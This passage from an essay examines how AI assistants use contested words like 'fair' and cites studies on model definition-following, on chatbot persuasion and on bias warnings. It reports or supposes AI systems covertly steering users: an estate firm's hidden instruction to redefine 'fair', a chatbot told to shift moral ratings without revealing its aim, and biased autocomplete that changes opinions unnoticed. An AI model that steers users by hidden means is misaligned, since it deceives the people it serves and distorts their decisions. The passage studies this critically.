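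Contracts were harder. In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" covers only the names listed in an exhibit, and the distributor must report any unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Wu and Xiao asked GPT-5.6 Terra whether the distributor had to report a confusingly similar name that was not on the list. It answered correctly only when given the definition. Across 1,500 contract questions, however, supplying the definitions corrected only 163 of its 320 wrong answers and made 83 correct answers wrong. Some of the remaining errors may be due to faults in the test, because language models drafted the questions and the answer key. One of the researchers checked 27 questions from across the study, mostly chosen because other models had disputed the answer, and judged 14 invalid or poorly supported.

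Smaller models may hardly follow a definition if it conflicts with a familiar label. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked models to sort political texts into categories, but attached each category's definition to a different label. For example, the definition of a march might appear under "rally". On news reports about protests, Mistral-7B followed the reassigned definitions in 11% of its answers and the original labels in 56%. On sentences from party manifestos, the figures were 3% and 30%.

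*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) seems to suggest the opposite, reporting that models rely heavily on the definitions they receive. Its evidence is that performance falls when researchers swap or corrupt the definitions, but this can happen without the model following the new definition. When Mishra and colleagues used reports of political violence, 65% of Mistral's answers matched neither the reassigned definition nor the original label.

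Mishra and colleagues also trained Mistral and a similar-sized Llama model further on human-labelled texts. Both models then kept to the original labels more often on all three sets of texts, and mostly did not follow the reassigned definitions any more reliably. If larger models behave the same way, an assistant that had learnt an unusual sense of "fair" in training might keep using it after its developer added a written definition. Worked examples may help, because Mistral followed the reassigned definitions much more often when the researchers also gave it examples labelled to match.

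Later remarks in a conversation can also weaken a definition. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, to interpret one common word as another, then measured which word it would use to finish a sentence. In their example, the model is told to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and has to say what the cat chased. Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the substitute word ("letter" in the example) from 0% to 59%. But after one ordinary sentence about a mouse, "mouse" was again the more likely word.

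An ordinary use of the redefined word, such as a sentence about posting a letter, weakened the instruction without reversing it. This is closer to what would happen if the woman kept using "fair" in her own sense after the assistant had announced a different one. The experiment covered only one model and measured which words the model produced, which may not show how it would interpret them.

Long conversations may add to the problem. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that models' answers drift away from the instructions a user gave at the start, but that the drift levels off and reminders reduce it. The woman could therefore restate her sense of "fair" whenever the word became important again. A lasting agreement about a word may also be harder to reach with a model than with a friend. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) found that people form conventions with other people,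 and models with other models, but that people and models do not form them together. According to *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), AI agents can identify abstract shapes for each other without forming the conceptual pacts that Brennan and Clark observed between people.

### When a sense needs marking

An assistant needs a rule for deciding which contested words to define, because defining all of them probably wouldn't avoid these problems. If an answer about an estate defined "fair", "need", "deserve" and "family", the woman would probably skip all four definitions, including the one that mattered.

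A reasonable rule is to state the intended sense of a word when the listener would probably assume a different one and the difference would change her conclusion. The original estate example meets both conditions. If an economics student asked the same question as an exercise about total benefit, the assistant would not need to explain "fair", because the student would already expect that sense.

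If the brother and sister had shared the caring and were equally well off, an equal split would be fair in both senses. The woman would misunderstand the assistant but still reach the right conclusion, so a definition would add little. But the assistant should also consider what else she is likely to use the answer for. Suppose she mentions that she will divide her own estate on the same principle, and that one of her children is much poorer than the other. The two senses would then lead to different wills, and the assistant should tell her which sense it means.

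An assistant sometimes needs to say that it is using a word in its ordinary sense, because the user expects a different one. A distributor who asks about the "Trademarks" in her contract will expect the assistant to use the contract's definition. If the assistant has seen only the clause about reporting misuse, and uses the word in its ordinary sense without saying so, she may report names that the contract doesn't cover.

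The rule is harder to apply when the assistant can't tell from a question which sense the listener will assume. If the senses would lead to different conclusions, the assistant should ask her which one she has in mind or give a separate answer for each.

"Probably" is also too high a threshold when a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only one in ten people in the woman's position would misunderstand "fair", but that each of them would give up a claim worth £10,000. If the sense were left unmarked, the people who asked would lose an average of £1,000 each, while an explanation would take them a few seconds to read. A small chance of misunderstanding is enough to justify a sentence of explanation for a decision like this, though even a large chance might not justify one for a remark about chilli.

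An assistant can follow the rule only if something alerts it that its sense differs from the one the listener expects. If it relied on its own uncertainty for this, it would miss many of the cases that matter. Wu and Xiao asked DeepSeek V4 Flash questions about invented business vocabularies without supplying the definitions. It got 229 of 761 wrong at first, and on 93 of those it gave the same wrong answer ten more times. For common words with a new meaning, its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones. Developers could instead identify value terms that tend to cause trouble in consequential advice, such as "fair" in questions about wills or "private" in questions about personal data, and train the assistant to state its standard whenever it uses them.

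### What developers' published rules require

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its Claude models to be honest and to avoid actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". It generally ranks ethical conduct, including honesty, above helpfulness to the businesses that build products on Claude. If the estate firm gave Claude its hidden instruction, honesty should normally take priority. Anthropic calls this ranking "holistic rather than strict" and says that Claude may not always behave as the document describes.

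OpenAI calls its Model Spec "our formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's summary of the rules, says that its models should help users "make their own best decisions", which involves "avoiding steering users with an agenda". The hidden instruction would be steering of this kind. But OpenAI lets developers override most of its guidelines, within limits that it sets, so the woman's protection would depend on whether the firm could override this one.

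None of these statements mentions word senses, and they fit a deliberate change of sense better than an accidental one. In the training accident case, nobody is deceiving the woman or has an agenda, but she is just as wrong about what the answer means. To cover her case, a developer would need a rule about what users are likely to understand.

The developer would also need to check whether its models followed the rule. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for how well models follow OpenAI's spec, which includes default behaviour on honesty. To test for unstated senses of "fair", the developer could ask a model many versions of the woman's question and check whether each answer made clear which standard of fairness it applied.

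## What experiments show about chatbot influence and about warnings

A developer can check whether its model states what it means by "fair", but this won't show how the statement affects the reader. Psychologists and political scientists have measured how much chatbots change people's opinions, and some have tested whether warnings reduce the change. The chatbots in these experiments supplied arguments or information, while the assistant in the invented estate example gave the woman only a verdict, "Yes, it is fair", so the results apply to her case only indirectly.

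### Moral judgements two weeks after a chat

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, showed 53 young adults in Hong Kong eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job poorly. Participants rated how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved. After rating each act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated it again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the participant's rating. For the other four, the controls, a chatbot running on the same language model chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts once more.

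The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. It was instructed not to reveal the direction and to rely on questions and comparisons. It might bring up foreseeable harm or the duties of a role to make someone stricter, and motives or the pressure of the situation to make someone more lenient.

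| Average immorality rating | Before the chat | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Psychologists often express such changes as Cohen's d, the difference divided by the spread of the scores, and conventionally count 0.8 as large. Right after the chats, d was 1.58 for strictness and 0.83 for leniency. Two weeks later it was 2.27 for strictness (2.07 in the paper's abstract) and 1.05 for leniency. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger, but the ratings at two weeks did not differ significantly from those right after the chat, so there is better evidence that the effect lasted than that it grew.

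The chatbot probably accounts for less of the two-week change than the table suggests. It always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people repeat them, because some were extreme only by chance. Teng and colleagues checked for this using control acts that had started on the same side of the scale. Those ratings barely moved during the five minutes, so the immediate effect looks real. But over the following two weeks, control ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly, while the ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same, so the gap between them narrowed.

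Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them. They infer this from ratings of how likeable and convincing each chatbot was, which did not differ significantly between the moral and neutral chats. But a person can notice that a chatbot is steering her and still like it, and it is unclear what a rating of "convincing" means for a neutral chat about cats. The researchers did not directly ask participants whether they had noticed the attempt.

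The ratings are also hard to interpret because giving a rating is itself a way of using a word. Someone who lowers her rating of the manager from 7 to 6 may think better of him. Or she may have decided that an act must be worse than she used to think before it counts as very immoral, like the diner who adjusted her threshold for "spicy" without changing her mind about the chilli. The punishment ratings changed much less consistently than the immorality ratings, which fits the second possibility. Teng and colleagues have a simpler explanation, that the chatbot's instructions were about immorality and deciding on a punishment is a separate judgement. Their results can't show which explanation is right.

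### Value priorities within half an hour

In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), Rahman, Sadek and Desai found an effect that disappeared by the participants' next task. They asked 200 US adults to write advice on three real dilemmas and to fill in a questionnaire about their values after each. In one dilemma, a 23-year-old wants to move out of the family home but does most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability.

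Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that set out the considerations already present in the dilemma. The chatbots were instructed to help people reason without recommending anything or promoting any value. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

The questionnaire compared how much weight people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, and to social values, such as tradition and concern for others. Compared with people who only read, those who had talked to a chatbot shifted towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, depending on the chatbot (effect sizes of 0.37 to 0.51). By the end of the third dilemma the difference was close to zero, because the chat groups' scores had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27 points and the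 reading group's had risen by 0.11.

Rahman and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a person's lasting priorities, which change slowly over years, from the values active while she makes a particular judgement. A conversation can bring some values to mind, and their influence fades as she turns to something else. However, the chats took about four minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time spent thinking may explain part of the effect.

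### Why one change lasted and the other did not

Teng and colleagues asked people about the same eight acts each time. A participant could remember a reason the chatbot had given her, or the number she had chosen, and repeat it two weeks later. Rahman and colleagues gave people a new dilemma and a new set of questions each time, so remembering an earlier answer helped them much less. A person could easily keep a changed opinion about one manager without changing what she thinks about anyone else.

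Another difference is that the Hong Kong chatbot had a target and chose its points to reach it, while the American participants' chatbots had no target. The Hong Kong control group talked about pets, which gave them no reason to think harder about a manager's favouritism, so some of the effect there may have come just from spending five minutes on the question. The American control group, by contrast, had read and thought about the dilemma, which made it harder for the chatbots to produce a difference.

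If the chatbot uses "fair" in a revised sense without saying so, it could give the woman a false belief about her mother's estate or change how she uses the word. The false belief would be about a single case, like the judgements in Hong Kong, and might last as they did. The changed usage would matter when her cousin asked for advice about a different estate, which is more like moving on to a new dilemma. If the comparison holds, the false belief would last longer than the changed usage. The comparison is loose, though, because neither experiment gave a word a revised sense.

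### How large the effects are

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, give a better idea of how large persuasive effects generally are, because they analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In their first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. Conversations with AI raised agreement by about 13 points more than a neutral chat did, compared with 8.3 points for elite competitive debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent no faster than a debater could write them, its effect fell by about 4 points.

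Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage over people mainly to the amount of information it can supply quickly. "Yes, it is fair" supplies almost none, so its effect on the woman may be smaller. But it may also be larger, because she asked for the verdict without knowing the answer, whereas the participants had a proposal chosen for them and many already opposed it. In the earlier probability calculation, her belief changed without any argument, only because she trusted that the assistant was using "fair" in its ordinary sense. Neither consideration is enough to predict how much a real listener would change her mind.

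### Warnings about the source and about bias

A user can be warned that an AI wrote a message, that the AI may be biased or mistaken, or that it is using a word in a particular sense. The woman already knows that she is talking to an AI, but she can't infer from this that it has a slant, and knowing about the slant wouldn't be enough for her to work out what it means by "fair".

Participants in the Hong Kong and American experiments knew that they were talking to an AI, but their answers still changed, which suggests that knowing the source doesn't prevent influence. The experiments don't show whether knowing the source reduces influence, because neither included a group who thought that a person was writing. Rahman and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which they say persuasion "survived disclosure". They don't specify whether users learned that the AI was trying to persuade them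 or only that it was an AI, which users could know without suspecting an attempt to persuade them.

Researchers have studied warnings about bias in more detail, starting from work on writing assistants. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both what these people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

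Jakesch then joined a larger study led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. A preprint of it, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. While participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty, an AI assistant suggested sentence completions that favoured one side. Participants' attitudes moved towards that side, and most of them noticed neither the bias nor its influence. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale, and adds that it occurred even in people who did not accept the suggestions.

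Some participants received a warning before they wrote, and others received an explanation afterwards. Neither significantly reduced the shift. Accounts of the study differ over how specific these messages were. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had told people the AI was biased, but "nothing helped". The design blog Unsung, in *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*, quotes a passage from the published paper that compares the messages to the brief, general notes in real products, such as the reminder that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A note like that gives readers little idea of what to look out for.

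More specific warnings had some effect in an experiment reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). The 2,144 American participants each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control has the benefits its supporters claim. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale.

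Agreement fell by only 0.93 points among participants who first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. It fell by 0.86 points, 28% less than without a warning, among those given the strongest warning, which added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Both warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than a general note that AI has biases which its developers try to correct. The strongest warning led people to write more and argue back, but most of the chatbot's effect remained.

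Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, found that even a general warning can help. Participants imagined they were doctors and classified pictures of tissue as healthy or diseased according to which of two colours was more common. An AI gave them systematically wrong recommendations. People who had read a warning about possible errors and biases picked up less of the AI's bias, but they still made more mistakes than people who worked without the AI.

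These results may differ because people could act on some warnings more easily than others. Anyone who doubted the AI's diagnosis could look at the colours again. The partisan warnings didn't give people a way to check ChatGPT's economics, but they did suggest which way to discount it. People who used the biased writing assistant could hardly check which opinion on the death penalty was right, and a general warning gave them little indication of which way to correct. This is a guess from three very different experiments, but it would explain why a similar general warning worked for tissue samples and failed for political opinions.

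If it is right, telling the woman that the assistant "may be biased" would not help her much. She would not know that the problem was the word "fair", and might become just as suspicious of what the assistant had told her about inheritance tax. The warnings in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment had similar side effects, since they also protected mistaken beliefs from a chatbot instructed to tell the truth and reduced people's trust in AI generally. If the assistant instead said that by "fair" it meant whatever produces the greatest total benefit, she could discount only its verdict on what was fair and keep trusting the rest of its advice.

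None of these experiments tested a warning about the sense of a word. The studies of whether language models keep to a stated definition don't show what people do with one, which is the question here.

### Why these results don't isolate the meaning of a word

A chatbot that persuades someone that an act is less immoral usually gives her reasons. If it also changed what she meant by "immoral", her rating would reflect both the reasons and the change in meaning, and statistical analysis could not separate them. The same is true of the policy conversations and the economics lessons, in which the AI made many claims at once. This is not a criticism of the studies, since they were not designed to study word meaning.

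Williams-Ceci and colleagues come closer, because they report that the information in the suggestions doesn't fully explain the change in attitudes. The assistant's choice of words could explain the rest, but so could something else in the interaction. Rahman and colleagues note that the interactive assistant in that study changed people's attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as fixed text, which suggests that writing with the assistant mattered.

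Rahman and colleagues also found evidence that people pick up a chatbot's vocabulary. They compared each participant's advice with the messages from her own chatbot, and with messages the same chatbot had sent to someone else about the same dilemma. The advice shared more words with the participant's own conversation and was closer to it in meaning. The overlap was mostly in single words, since the longest run of shared words averaged fewer than two. However, a person can pick up the word "fair" from a chatbot and still use it in her own sense.

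### An experiment that would

To isolate the effect of a word's sense, an experiment would have to change the sense while keeping the facts and arguments the same. It could use the estate example. Each participant would read about a sister who did all the caring and a brother who did none, both equally well off, and would see the sister ask an assistant whether an equal split is fair. The researchers would write four replies themselves and show each participant one at random.

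| | Unflagged | Marked |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary sense** | "No, it is not fair." | "By 'fair' I mean giving each child what is due. In that sense, it is not fair." |
| **Revised sense** | "Yes, it is fair." | "By 'fair' I mean producing the greatest total benefit. In that sense, it is fair." |

In this story, the revised sense always comes with a yes and the ordinary sense with a no, so researchers using it alone could not separate the effect of the sense from the effect of hearing approval. Half the participants should read a different story, in which the two children shared the caring but the brother is much poorer. An equal split then gives each child what is due but does not do the most good, so the ordinary sense comes with a yes and the revised sense with a no. The unflagged replies would also need an extra sentence about something irrelevant, such as probate forms, so that the flagged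 replies were not longer.

First, the researchers should show a separate group the question without a reply and ask what "fair" means in it. If most of that group took it to mean total benefit, the "revised" sense would already be the usual reading.

To measure the user's conclusion, the experiment would ask participants, before and after the reply, how likely an equal split is to give each child what is due, how likely it is to do the most good, and whether the sister should agree to it. A "yes" with no stated sense reads the same whichever sense is meant, so in both stories it should make people more confident that each child gets what is due. Stating the sense should change that confidence little when the sense is ordinary and a lot when it is revised. If the change were no larger for the revised sense, stating the sense would not be protecting people in the way that the probability calculation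 predicts.

A fifth group could read only that an equal split would do the most good in total or, in the other story, that it would not. They would learn the same fact as people who saw the marked revised reply, but without the word "fair". If, in the first story, people who saw the marked reply were more willing to accept the split than the fifth group, "fair" would still be making the split more appealing after the assistant had explained the word, as Stevenson's account suggests it might.

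**Later use of the word.** Participants would then judge new estates without an assistant, in the same session and again two weeks later. The stories would vary how much caring each child had done and how poor each one was. A participant who had adopted the revised sense of "fair" would start calling divisions fair because they helped the poorer child, but so would one who had changed her mind about what matters. The researchers could partly distinguish these cases by also asking which division the family should choose. If a participant still wanted to reward caring but no longer called that "fair", she would have changed how she used the word but kept her values.

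**Ability to report the definition.** Participants would explain in their own words what the assistant had meant by "fair", then choose between several definitions. This would directly measure whether an unflagged use was covert, which likeability ratings can't do. It would also show how many people had read a marked definition and forgotten it. These questions have to come after the first two measures because they would alert people to the word.

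Finally, the researchers would tell all participants which sense the assistant had used, and ask whether they wanted to change their conclusion, whether they felt misled and whether they would trust the assistant again. This should include the ordinary-sense groups, since some people may be annoyed by any late explanation. The researchers should tell half the participants in the first session and the other half only after the two-week questions, to see whether being told early undoes a change in usage.

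The experiment might need about 3,136 participants, which is far more than the 53 people in Hong Kong but not many more than the 2,582 who took part in the writing-assistant experiments. This illustrative figure assumes that opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between the effect of marking a revised sense and the effect of marking an ordinary one. At the 5% significance level, each of the four groups would then need about 4 × 25² × 2.8² ÷ 5² = 784 people. Using people's first answers to allow for their starting opinions would reduce the number.
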